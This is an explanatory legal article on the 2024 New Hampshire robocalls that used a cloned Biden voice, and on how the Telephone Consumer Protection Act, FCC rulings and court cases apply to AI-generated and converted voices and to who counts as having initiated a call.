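# Cloned-voice robocalls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act

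## The New Hampshire calls and the law on robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), 47 U.S.C. § 227, is the main United States law on robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials or that play a recording in place of a live speaker. Among other things, the act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that Congress did not define. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules under the act and can fine people who break them.

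Voice cloning uses a model to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a robocall in which a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote that Tuesday. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state crimes, and a court order against him closed a civil suit over the calls, according to the League of Women Voters, the civic group that brought the suit with three people who received them.

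### Making and sending the calls

Kramer had spent decades in campaigns and claimed to have worked in 38 states. The League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Amended Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes a party at which Paul Carpenter, a travelling magician familiar with AI tools, played Kramer a fake recording of Senator Lindsey Graham. In September 2023 Kramer paid Carpenter $100 to make him a Graham recording and tested it on 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina. He later boasted that it drew four times the response of a generic automated voice, a figure for which he is the only source.

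The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which imposed the fine, gives the fullest official account of what came next. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a Texas company that had run automated calls for him since 2010, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night, though he did not yet have a recording. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed Carpenter a script, which he says he wrote himself. Carpenter ran it through ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo. According to the plaintiffs, the audio cost Carpenter one dollar to make.

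Sources differ slightly on the dates. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), a ruling in the civil suit, dates the script to 19 January and Kramer's first suggestion of a Biden recording to November 2023, while Kramer told investigators that he asked for the recording two or three days before the calls. The FCC's date for the script is safer because the agency cites the email itself.

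That Saturday, Kramer also sent Voice Broadcasting a file of names and numbers, titled as a list of New Hampshire Democratic voters from the February 2020 presidential primary. He told the company to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, play the message to live people and answering machines, and finish by 8:45. The audio followed about half an hour later.

Kramer still needed a number to show on recipients' screens, and he chose the personal cell phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was treasurer of Granite for America, a political committee that was asking Democrats to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. Kramer found her number in the committee's federal filings. He wanted someone tied to the write-in effort and a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call. Sullivan knew nothing about it. Sending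 false or misleading caller ID information is called spoofing.

On Sunday afternoon Voice Broadcasting proposed giving listeners a way to refuse further calls, which the recording lacked. With Kramer's agreement, the company added a closing passage in a different voice that told people to press two or call a number, which was Sullivan's. In the *Stipulation of Facts* (2024), the plaintiffs and the three companies in the case agreed, for the purposes of one motion, that Voice Broadcasting had "reviewed and edited the audio" before sending it out. The edit undercuts any suggestion that the company transmitted the calls without knowing what was in them. The plaintiffs also noted, citing a declaration filed in the case, that the company had no procedure for detecting cloned voices.

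Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the services and equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed some of them to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, meaning the phone company that first puts a call onto the public network. Lingo vouched for the displayed number at the highest level available. The last call went out at 7:12 p.m.

### The message and its reception

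The voice opened by naming the coming primary and complaining that Republicans were trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into their own contest. "What a bunch of malarkey," it said. Kramer told investigators that he included the word because it was Biden's signature phrase and "gets people's attention". The message told listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. It then said, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The recording did not give Kramer's name, his company's name or a number that would reach him.

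People who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The script does not explicitly say otherwise, but the FCC and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire both read "save your vote" as implying that they cannot, and it is hard to see how else a listener would understand it.

The imitation was good enough that all three individual plaintiffs recognized the voice as Biden's, according to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024). One of them, James Fieseher, listened for 15 to 20 seconds and hung up only when he realized that the president would not ask him to stay away from the polls. Another recipient, Gail Huntley, also thought the voice was Biden's and at first assumed that someone was using his words out of context. All three plaintiffs voted anyway, but they were experienced voters, one of them the chair of her town's Democrats, so their reactions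 are weak evidence of how the message affected people who follow politics less closely.

Sullivan learned of the calls at about 6:17 p.m., when a stranger called to ask about a political call he had just received from her number. By 8 p.m. she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know, and she cut short a dinner out to deal with them. On Monday morning she reported the matter to the New Hampshire attorney general's office.

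### Tracing the calls, and Kramer's explanation

Investigators trace a robocall back one company at a time, using each carrier's records of which customer or carrier handed it the call. This works whatever number the caller displays. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies registered with the FCC for this work, led the investigators to Lingo. Lingo named Life as the source of the traffic, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. A task force of state attorneys general examined ten of the group's traces and found Life at the start of each. On 6 February the FCC sent Lingo a letter demanding that it stop carrying unlawful robocalls, and state authorities sent similar demands to Life.

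Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed them. Spoofing hides the caller from the person who picks up, but it doesn't change the phone companies' records. The FCC cites Life's 7 February answer to a subpoena as its evidence that Kramer was the client. If that answer named him, investigators had his name sixteen days before the public did.

Carpenter made Kramer's role public. On the Monday after the calls, Kramer had sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "Shhhhhhh", and later asked Carpenter to delete their emails. When Carpenter heard of the criminal investigation, he went to NBC News, which published his account on 23 February. Kramer admitted his part within days.

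*Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (Ramer and Swenson, 2024), an Associated Press report, quotes Kramer as saying "Maybe I'm a villain today," but he said the country would be better for what he had done. He told the agency he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, not influence the election. In his press statement he put the cost at $500 and wrote that campaigns and political committees had been asking him for the same kind of thing. He denied that the calls had kept anyone at home, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, to get Phillips onto ballots in other states, but said that he had acted alone and that the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the calls.

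Some of the evidence fits Kramer's explanation that he meant the calls as a warning. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her contacts in the media, and that he "knew" she would "blow it up". But he also told his accomplice to keep quiet and delete the emails, and he waited a month until someone else exposed him, which a person trying to sound an alarm would not usually do. The FCC gave the explanation no weight in setting the fine. It did not need to disprove it, because Kramer could have intended both to teach the public a lesson and to make several thousand people believe, for an evening, that the president was calling them.

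### How many calls there were

Life told the FCC, in answer to a subpoena, that Voice Broadcasting had initiated 9,581 calls that day with Sullivan's number on display, and this is the figure usually given. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine against Lingo, gives Lingo's share as 3,978, a number that Lingo's own records supported in March 2024.

On 15 May, eight days before the commissioners voted on the notice, Lingo revised its answer and told the FCC that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life carrying Sullivan's number. FCC staff had no time to check the new figure and left it out of their calculation. The League's lawyers, who had used 3,978 in their complaint of 28 May, switched to 13,235 in their brief of 7 June.

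By every account Lingo carried only some of the calls, yet the figure for its share is larger than the total. Repeated attempts at numbers that did not answer might explain the difference, but that is a guess. In a footnote, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire attributes all 9,581 calls to Lingo, which the FCC's notice does not do. The court's main text puts the number at nearly 10,000, "perhaps more". Kramer's own figure of 5,000 is the number of people on his list, not of calls.

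The dispute did not affect the federal fines, because the FCC charged only for calls its staff had checked individually, 3,000 in Kramer's case and 2,000 in Lingo's. It would matter more in a private suit. At the TCPA's basic rate of $500 a violation, 9,581 unlawful calls would come to about $4.8 million and 13,235 to about $6.6 million if every recipient sued.

### What Congress wrote in 1991

Congress passed the TCPA to curb telemarketing, which it found could be "an intrusive invasion of privacy" and a nuisance when unrestricted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire took this wording from an earlier appeals court decision. The injury Congress had in mind was the interruption itself, such as an automated call during dinner.

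The main prohibitions, in § 227(b), follow from that. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* lists them as covering calls to emergency lines, hospital rooms and cell phones, recorded messages to homes, unsolicited advertising by fax, and automatic dialing that ties up two or more lines of the same business at once. Congress defined an autodialer, formally an "automatic telephone dialing system", as equipment able to store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (1999) contains the same definition.

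Section 227(b) does not mention impersonation. A violation does not depend on whether the voice belongs to the person it sounds like or whether the message is true. The subsection requires "prior express consent" from the person called, so Biden's permission would not have affected whether the New Hampshire calls were lawful. The same consent rules would have applied if he had recorded the script himself.

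### The parts of section 227

Three subsections bear on a call like Kramer's. The first, § 227(b), contains two bans on voice calls. One covers cell phones and the other protected lines mentioned above, and requires consent if the call uses either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The other covers residential lines and applies only to calls that use such a voice. This difference helps the plaintiffs, who all received the call on home landlines, because they do not have to show that Voice Broadcasting used an autodialer. An autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, which would have been awkward to argue when the company was calling a list of particular voters. Congress also allowed the FCC to exempt noncommercial calls to homes, which opens the way to a defense for political calls.

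The FCC's standards under § 227(d) require recorded messages to state who is calling and give a telephone number. The rules also require some callers to offer a working way to opt out.

Congress later added § 227(e) through the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The subsection bars anyone from causing a caller ID service to send misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. One supporter, Representative Eliot Engel, told the House that most people thought the number on their screen was "ironclad". Unlike the earlier provisions, § 227(e) makes deception part of the offense, but only deception about the displayed number or name, so it does not cover a caller who clones a voice and shows his own number.

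| Subsection | Subject | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| § 227(b) | Autodialers, artificial or prerecorded voices, consent | The FCC, state attorneys general, people called |
| § 227(d) | What a recorded message must state | The FCC, state attorneys general |
| § 227(e) | False caller ID | The FCC, state attorneys general |

The FCC enforces all three mainly through fines, which it calls forfeitures. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents; Florida's, for example, has sued the phone company Smartbiz Telecom under the TCPA over robocalls on its network. Of the three, only § 227(b) lets people who receive unlawful calls sue. They can ask a court to stop the calls and can claim their actual loss or $500 for each violation, whichever is greater, and a judge may triple the award if the defendant acted willfully or knowingly. Because § 227(d) and § 227(e) have no such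 clause, someone who wants damages because a message left out the caller's name has to tie that omission to subsection (b), and someone whose complaint is only about a false number has to leave it to the authorities.

The two main federal proceedings over the New Hampshire calls divided along these lines. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) pointed out that the FCC never accused Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA's restrictions on robocalls. It fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, for the borrowed number. The claim about the voice came from the League and the three voters, who sued under § 227(b). The largest penalty in the affair therefore settles nothing about whether the cloned voice was itself against the law. That depends on the separate elements of § 227, which are, in the order in which a case would reach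 them:

1. Voice: whether speech from a cloning model is an "artificial or prerecorded voice", as the FCC ruled on 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls.
2. Initiator: which of Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo initiated the calls, when Kramer planned them and never dialed a number.
3. Consent: whether a political message to a home landline needs the prior express consent of the person called.
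4. Identification: what the recording had to state about its source, and whether Sullivan's number could serve as a way to opt out.
5. Caller ID: whether the person who chose the false number meant to defraud or cause harm, and what the phone company that vouched for it had to check.
6. Penalty: how much each violation costs, who can collect, and whether anyone pays.

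## Whether a cloned voice is an "artificial or prerecorded voice"

Section 227(b) can apply to a call because of the equipment that dialed it or the voice on it. Kramer's calls went out through a company that dials by machine, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out most claims based on dialing equipment.

### Dialing from a list

The statute refers to equipment that can "store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". This wording leaves some doubt about whether the definition includes a machine that stores numbers but has no generator.

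Noah Duguid's case depended on that doubt. Facebook kept texting him about attempts to log in to an account he had never opened, and he could not make the texts stop. He argued that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the phrase about the number generator applies to storing as well as producing, as a phrase at the end of a list usually does. She noted that Congress was concerned about machines that dial emergency lines at random or tie up all the consecutively numbered lines of one business. Duguid's reading would make almost any modern cell phone an autodialer. Duguid warned that number generators would soon be obsolete, and the Court answered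 that it could not rewrite the act to update it.

Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a list of people who had voted in a Democratic primary, so the numbers didn't come from a number generator. Because Congress defined an autodialer by what the equipment can do, a plaintiff could still argue that the company's system contained a generator, even if nobody used it that Sunday. The plaintiff would need evidence of what the system contained, and the argument wouldn't help people called on a home landline, like the three voters who sued. The National Law Review describes a 2026 case in which the court considered only the voice, not the autodialer, because the claim involved a residential line. The plaintiff lost because the only caller he had described was speaking live.

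*Duguid* "does not affect" the ban on artificial and prerecorded voices, Sotomayor wrote in a passage reproduced in Alvaria's *Facebook Ruling and the TCPA*. Section 227(b) does not cover a political campaign whose software dials 5,000 chosen voters and connects each of them to a volunteer, as long as the software has no number generator. If the campaign replaces the volunteer with a machine's voice, § 227(b) applies, provided that the voice counts as artificial or prerecorded.

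### A clone played from a recording

The New Hampshire message used a prerecorded voice in the ordinary sense, so the act covered the calls without any new ruling on AI. Carpenter made the audio file on Saturday, and Voice Broadcasting played it to thousands of people on Sunday. The FCC called it a "recorded voice" in its order fining Kramer.

A recorded message uses a prerecorded voice if it began with a person speaking, and an artificial voice if it did not. A defendant could argue that a speech model's output is neither, citing *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit found that the ordinary meaning of "voice" in 1991 was a sound from the human larynx. A speech model has no larynx, so on this argument a recording of its output contains no voice. But if every voice had to come from a larynx, the word "artificial" would have nothing to describe.

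When the voice is heard also matters. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee texted Jacob Howard, who lives in Arizona, a video of Ivanka Trump. The file downloaded to his phone automatically but played only if he tapped it. Howard sued, and in the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026) two of the three judges ruled against him. They accepted that a text message is a call and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. But Congress had prohibited making or initiating a call "using" such a voice, and Judge Daniel Collins read those verbs as referring to how a call begins. In his view, the nuisance Congress described is picking up the phone and immediately hearing a machine, not being asked by a live caller to listen to a recording. Collins added that a wider reading would be absurd because it would let a business play instrumental music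 to a person on hold but not a song with words.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting, thought the majority had added a word to the statute, since Congress prohibited making a call with an artificial or prerecorded voice and never required the call to begin with one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, took the same view in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026). The lawyers Backman and Taub (2026), in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*, thought the majority's decision was the first from a federal appeals court to draw this line so clearly. According to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, a federal district court in Illinois reasoned much as the majority did. It took "making" a call to mean dialing or placing it, which does not cover a live operator who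 plays a recording partway through.

None of this would help anyone defending the New Hampshire calls, because the cloned voice was the first thing people heard when they answered. It wouldn't help with the copies left on answering machines either, because the Ninth Circuit majority's reading also covers voicemails that are recorded from start to finish.

A plaintiff still has to give a court some reason to think that a voice was recorded. Matthew Mayhew, who sued a company called Home Care Pulse in Kansas, relied on the fact that his voicemails were generic and nearly identical, even where the message broke off mid-sentence. On 25 June 2026 Judge Holly Teeter found this enough for the case to go forward, according to TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026), though the company had raised only one challenge in its motion. Such evidence will be harder to find as callers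 replace recordings with software that composes each call afresh, because the messages will vary.

### What the FCC decided in February 2024

The FCC had taken up cloned voices before the New Hampshire calls. In November 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls and said that voice cloning seemed to fall under the existing ban. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged the agency to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The commissioners unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling on 2 February. The FCC released the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on 8 February, and it took effect the same day.

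Its reasoning takes up five paragraphs. The commissioners described the two bans in § 227(b) and noted that Congress had not defined the key terms. They then "confirmed" that the statutory phrase covers "current AI technologies that resemble human voices" and those that generate a call's content using a prerecorded voice. They wrote that messages in a cloned voice are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A caller therefore needs the called person's prior express consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption, and must follow the rules on what a recorded message has to contain.

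The test does not depend on whether a call deceives anyone. The commissioners accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy people, but applied the act to those calls anyway so that people could choose whether to receive them. The FCC deliberately used the word "confirm" because it was stating what it took the 1991 text to mean already, rather than announcing a new prohibition. On that reading, the act would have covered such calls on 21 January 2024.

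Commissioner Geoffrey Starks asked, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?" That is most of the argument, and it is a good one. Speech synthesizers existed well before Congress put "artificial" next to "prerecorded" in 1991. Congress presumably meant a voice that no one had recorded, and machine speech is the obvious example. Still, the FCC noted that no commenter opposed its conclusions, so it did not have to answer the best arguments against them.

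The FCC referred to "court decisions" for support but cited one, *Trim*. Lucine Trim had received marketing texts and argued that they used a prerecorded voice, since one dictionary definition of "voice" is any medium of expression. The Ninth Circuit held that a voice has to be audible. Trim had also argued that requiring sound would make the word "artificial" superfluous. The judges replied that the word describes a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence".

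The sentence suits the FCC's purpose, but it is dictum, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. Trim's complaint had nothing to do with synthetic speech, and the judges had said earlier in the opinion that they need not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". They had also insisted on giving "voice" its 1991 meaning, yet they cited a 2021 magazine article about AI voice actors for "artificial".

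The FCC's precedent on soundboard software was more relevant. This software lets a live agent carry on a conversation by playing short recorded clips. NorthStar Alarm, which sells home security systems, and Yodel Technologies, whose software it used, had petitioned the FCC over such calls. NorthStar wanted a ruling that the calls fell outside the ban because a person chose every clip. Yodel wanted a waiver for calls it had already made. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected. According to NCLC (2019), the calls numbered nearly 78 million, Yodel advertised that it used AI to bring up the best response at the right time, and a federal court in Oklahoma had already found both companies liable.

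In December 2020, the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau denied the petitions without a vote of the commissioners (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*, 2020). It reasoned that a call begun with a recorded voice remains a recorded-voice call even if a live agent controls the recording. In 2024, the commissioners adopted that reasoning and extended it to AI, whether the software invents a voice or imitates a real person's from an audio clip. They also refused to exempt technology claimed to be the equivalent of a live agent.

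Some businesses had hoped that a sufficiently interactive conversation with AI would count as a live call from a human being, according to LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024). LexBlog concludes that the FCC's ruling rules out this theory, "at least under current AI technologies".

That last qualification reflects the FCC's use of the word "current". In its 2023 inquiry, the agency asked whether it was "necessary or even possible" to decide about future kinds of AI. Few callers in late 2026 use the software of February 2024, so on a very literal reading the ruling is already going out of date. But if a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, the ruling's reasoning also covers the more convincing voices that better models produce. The word "current" is probably most useful to the FCC, because it leaves the agency room to treat some later technology differently.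 In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI.

### Speech generated during the call

A conversational agent is software that generates spoken replies to the person on the line. Unless it also plays stored clips, it produces all its speech during the call, so "prerecorded" is a poor description. The need for consent then depends on "artificial" alone, so the 2024 ruling makes a real difference here. In its inquiry the FCC had singled out AI "interacting with consumers as though they were live human callers", and in the ruling it applied the ban to voices that "interact with consumers".

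Trim, a plaintiff, made the best argument for the companies that run such agents. She said Congress had been worried about calls with nobody on the other end, where a person gets a fixed message and cannot ask a question or complain. The judges would not consider this argument because they thought the text was clear enough without it. A company could now point out that its agent answers questions and responds to complaints.

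However, the evidence of what Congress intended mostly favors the FCC. Congress found that people considered automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", and the Ninth Circuit in *Howard* contrasted artificial and recorded voices with "the voice of a live person". An AI agent that talks well is still not a person, and its ability to make thousands of calls at once makes it more like the calling machines of 1991 than a human salesman.

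A company might have a stronger argument under the residential ban, which covers the use of such a voice "to deliver a message". The ban on calls to cell phones does not contain that phrase. NorthStar had argued that soundboards did not deliver a message, since the agent played many short clips rather than one continuous recording. The bureau disagreed, finding that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message", as quoted on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary. NorthStar's argument is somewhat stronger for a conversational agent with no fixed script. But many such agents are used to convey something particular, such as an offer or a reason to vote, and a court could easily call that a message.

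The majority's reasoning in *Howard* leaves companies more room. If the act applies only to how a call begins, a company can have a person say hello and ask whether the listener is willing to talk to an automated assistant, and what follows is not a violation. The judges' example involved a live caller who asked first. It's less clear how they would treat a human greeter who hands over to a clone of her own voice without mentioning it, because the listener would have had no choice, and that choice was an important part of the majority's explanation. A call that an AI agent opens and a person takes over is covered on either the majority's reading or the dissent's. An agent that only answers the phone is outside the ban, because the customer made the call.

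AI assistants also send texts, but under *Trim* a text without sound uses no voice, even if an AI wrote it. Starks and Commissioner Anna Gomez did both refer to texts in their statements on the ruling, and Gomez (2024) wrote of "robocalls and robotexts" in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*.

A man named Trupia ran into several of these limits when he sued a company over messages from an AI assistant called Amber, complaining that it had put him into a marketing campaign without his written consent. According to Midpage's case summary, *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises*, the court considered whether the sender had used an autodialer and whether the texts were "prerecorded voice" messages, and dismissed his TCPA claims. *Duguid* would be an obstacle to his autodialer claim if Amber was writing to a stored list of customers,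 and *Trim* would defeat the voice claim if the messages were silent. If Amber had phoned him instead, Trupia could have relied on the FCC's ruling, and the company would have had to argue about the meaning of "artificial".

### A live speaker with a converted voice

Voice conversion software changes the sound of a person's speech while they talk, so that the listener hears somebody else's voice. The FCC's stated reason does not fit this case well, because the words, timing and answers all come from a person speaking on the line, and only the sound comes from a model.

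Lawyers drew tests from the ruling that give different answers for voice conversion. Inside Global Tech emphasized that the restrictions apply despite the "presence of a live agent on the call" who controls the voice to make it seem that someone else is talking, which describes voice conversion fairly well. Another commentary, on JD Supra, concluded that what matters is whether the call is "a real person speaking in real time". Under that test, a caller with a converted voice has a good argument for being outside the act.

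The soundboard precedent, on which the FCC relied, doesn't settle whether a voice produced by voice conversion is artificial. The clips in that case were undoubtedly recordings, and the only question was whether a live operator made a difference. Arguing that a live operator cannot exempt an artificial voice from the statute assumes that the converted voice is artificial, which is the point in dispute.

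The statute's wording leans toward coverage. Congress regulated the voice, not the choice of words, and the listener hears a voice generated by a model. A defendant would reply that ordinary digital phone service also takes speech apart and rebuilds it at the other end, and nobody calls the result artificial. A court would have to decide how much alteration makes a voice artificial. It could sensibly draw the line where the listener no longer hears the speaker's own voice, which would cover voice conversion but not ordinary phone service.

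The purpose of the act suggests the opposite reading. A caller using a converted voice, like any other live caller, can talk to only one person at a time and can be argued with. The wrong in such a call is the impersonation, which § 227(b) does not prohibit. But courts have recently read the TCPA according to the ordinary meaning of its words, as in *Duguid*, so the argument from the text is probably slightly stronger.

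This affects the frauds that the commissioners described in their statements. Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel mentioned grandparents who believe that their grandchild is begging for money, and Starks mentioned parents who hear their child claim to have been kidnapped. A swindler can play a short recording of a child crying, which the TCPA plainly covers if it opens the call. A longer conversation requires either a conversational agent or a person with a converted voice. Such fraud is a crime regardless of the TCPA, but the TCPA could also let the person called sue for damages. That right is least certain when the swindler speaks live through a converted voice.

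### How much the ruling counts in court

Starks wanted to give state attorneys general "certainty of authority" to go after callers who use cloned voices, and for sixteen months the ruling nearly did. The Hobbs Act sends challenges to FCC orders straight to the federal courts of appeals, and many judges took this to mean that a district court hearing an ordinary lawsuit had to accept the agency's reading of the TCPA. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had held this, including the Ninth Circuit but not the First Circuit, which covers New Hampshire.

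The Supreme Court rejected that view on 20 June 2025, in a case about unwanted faxes. The plaintiffs had lost their status as a class because of an FCC declaratory ruling, the same kind of document as the one on AI voices. The justices held by six votes to three that district courts must interpret the law for themselves, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the trial judge was "not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA", as quoted in Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*. He added that courts should still give the agency's view "appropriate respect". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that a company that had passed up the chance to challenge an order in the court of appeals could not challenge it later in a district court.

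The holding covers both private lawsuits and government enforcement, according to the case summary *Supreme Court holds that Hobbs Act does not bind courts*. An attorney general or call recipient who sues over calls from an AI agent therefore has to persuade the judge that the FCC was right. "Appropriate respect" is a vague standard, and under it the FCC's ruling is about as persuasive as its reasons. Those reasons are essentially the point that no person is speaking, one remark from *Trim*, and an analogy with soundboards.

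Courts have already begun to depart from older and better-established FCC positions, such as the agency's long-held view that text messages are calls. In February 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed a claim that 1800Flowers.com had texted numbers on the national Do Not Call list. Hogan Lovells' *District Courts Increasingly Divided on Whether the TCPA Allows Do-Not-Call Claims* lists this among several rulings that "telephone call" does not include texts. A month earlier Chief Judge Randy Crane of the Southern District of Texas had ruled the other way, finding that the meaning of "call" in 1990 was broad enough to include a text (JD Supra, 2026). The Ninth Circuit also reconsidered the question in *Howard* and decided that it would count a text as a call even without deferring to the FCC.

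The AI ruling should survive this kind of scrutiny better than the ruling on texts. Ordinary people did not send text messages in 1991, so a judge has to either stretch the word "call" to cover them or decline to. "Artificial voice," in its ordinary sense, already covers a machine that talks, so a judge could reach the FCC's result from the statute alone, at least for a conversational agent that opens the call.

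A company with a lot of money at stake may still dispute whether a cloned voice is "artificial", since each unlawful call can cost at least $500 and, after *McLaughlin*, the FCC ruling that once settled the question in most of the country no longer does. A caller who plays a recording has much less reason to dispute it. Kramer's message would be a prerecorded voice even if the FCC withdrew its ruling, so a lawsuit over it can go straight to the question of who made the calls.

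## Who counts as having initiated the call

Section 227(b) makes it illegal to "make" a call to a cell phone, or "initiate" one to a home, with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented. Congress defined neither verb, which hardly matters when one business writes the message, owns the machine and dials the numbers. But in New Hampshire, six people and companies shared the work. The League and the three voters sued four of them: Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. They did not sue Carpenter, who made the recording, or ElevenLabs, whose software he used.

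The FCC interpreted the verbs "make" and "initiate" in a 2013 ruling about satellite television and a 2015 ruling about phone apps. The federal court in New Hampshire used both rulings.

### Liability for someone else's calls

In 2007 Philip Charvat sued EchoStar, whose satellite television business later became DISH Network, over 30 telemarketing calls, 27 of them recorded. Independent retailers of EchoStar subscriptions had made the calls. A federal court in Ohio ruled for EchoStar because the company did not control how its retailers found customers. In 2009 the federal government and four states sued DISH in Illinois over similar calls. Judges in both cases sent the parties to the FCC to find out what the TCPA meant.

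Charvat argued that a company initiates a call if it sets events in motion by authorizing and paying the people who dial. The federal government also wanted the FCC to treat a seller as initiating calls that market its goods. DISH answered that the act covers only the business that places the calls.

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013) defines initiating a call as taking "the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call", a definition that the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire later quoted. Someone with only a minor role in the chain of events generally does not initiate the call, so a seller usually does not initiate its telemarketer's calls. But the seller can be vicariously liable for them, meaning that it answers for violations by people who act on its behalf. The FCC took the rules for vicarious liability from the federal common law of agency. They cover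 formal agents, apparent authority (where a company lets outsiders believe that someone acts for it) and ratification (where it accepts the benefit of the calls afterwards).

According to *FCC Clarifies that a Seller May Be Held Vicariously Liable*, the FCC's examples of sellers that may be liable include one that wrote, approved or reviewed the caller's script, and one that should have known about violations and did not use its power to stop them. Even DISH had conceded, in a late filing, that a company could be liable if it directed the calls by handing over a list of people to call.

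DISH asked the D.C. Circuit to review two paragraphs of the ruling, but the court's *Judgment* (2014) dismissed the petition. According to Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court Holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law* (2014), the FCC had told the judges that its guidance on agency was not binding and deserved no deference from courts, so there was no final order to review. Courts that apply these examples do so because they find them a fair account of agency law.

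### Being "so involved" in a call

Two years after the DISH ruling, the FCC (2015) answered 21 petitions about the TCPA in a single order. Some came from companies whose apps sent texts on behalf of users, which raised the question of whether the company or the user had made the call.

The FCC said that initiating a call implies a "direct connection" with the making of it. A person has that connection by physically placing the call, or by being "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat them as having initiated it. The FCC decides this from the totality of the circumstances, in light of the purposes of the TCPA. ZwillGen's *Texting and Dialing Risks and Opportunities Evolve Under New FCC TCPA Order* lists control over a call's content, timing and recipients as examples of such involvement. For companies that serve callers, the FCC also considers whether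 they willfully enable fraudulent spoofing or knowingly let clients use a calling platform for unlawful purposes.

The FCC reached opposite conclusions about two apps that texted invitations to users' contacts. Glide, a video messaging service, had allegedly texted everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. The FCC found that, on those facts, Glide initiated the texts. TextMe wrote its invitations but sent them only after the user had tapped a button to invite friends, chosen which ones, and tapped again to send. The FCC held that the user initiated these texts because those choices "effectively program" the company's dialer. It called TextMe's control of the wording "a reason for concern", but not enough to change its conclusion.

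The FCC reasoned similarly about collect-call services, including one for prison inmates. These services play a recorded message before connecting the caller, but the FCC concluded that the person who dialed made the call and the service only connected it. Who initiated a call therefore depends more on who decided whether, when and whom to call than on who supplied the words or the equipment.

### Kramer, who dialed nothing

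By that measure, Kramer has the clearest direct connection to the New Hampshire calls. He chose the voters, the time, the message, the voice and the caller ID number, so he decided much more than a TextMe user does.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), in which a magistrate judge advised the trial judge on the claims against Kramer, bases his liability on agency law. The magistrate judge repeated the FCC's definition, which concerns physically placing a call, and accepted that Kramer had not dialed the numbers. But the judge concluded that he was liable for the actions of "his agents and Co-Defendants", Voice Broadcasting and Life, and of their agents.

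The recommendation covers this in one paragraph. Kramer had not answered the suit, so the law treated him as having admitted the facts in the complaint, and nobody argued his side. Ordinary agency law covers anyone who engages someone else to act for him, so Kramer would have had a weak argument that the FCC's agency guidance did not apply to him because the FCC wrote it for companies selling goods and he was selling nothing. He had also supplied the script and the list of people to call, two kinds of control that came up in the DISH proceeding.

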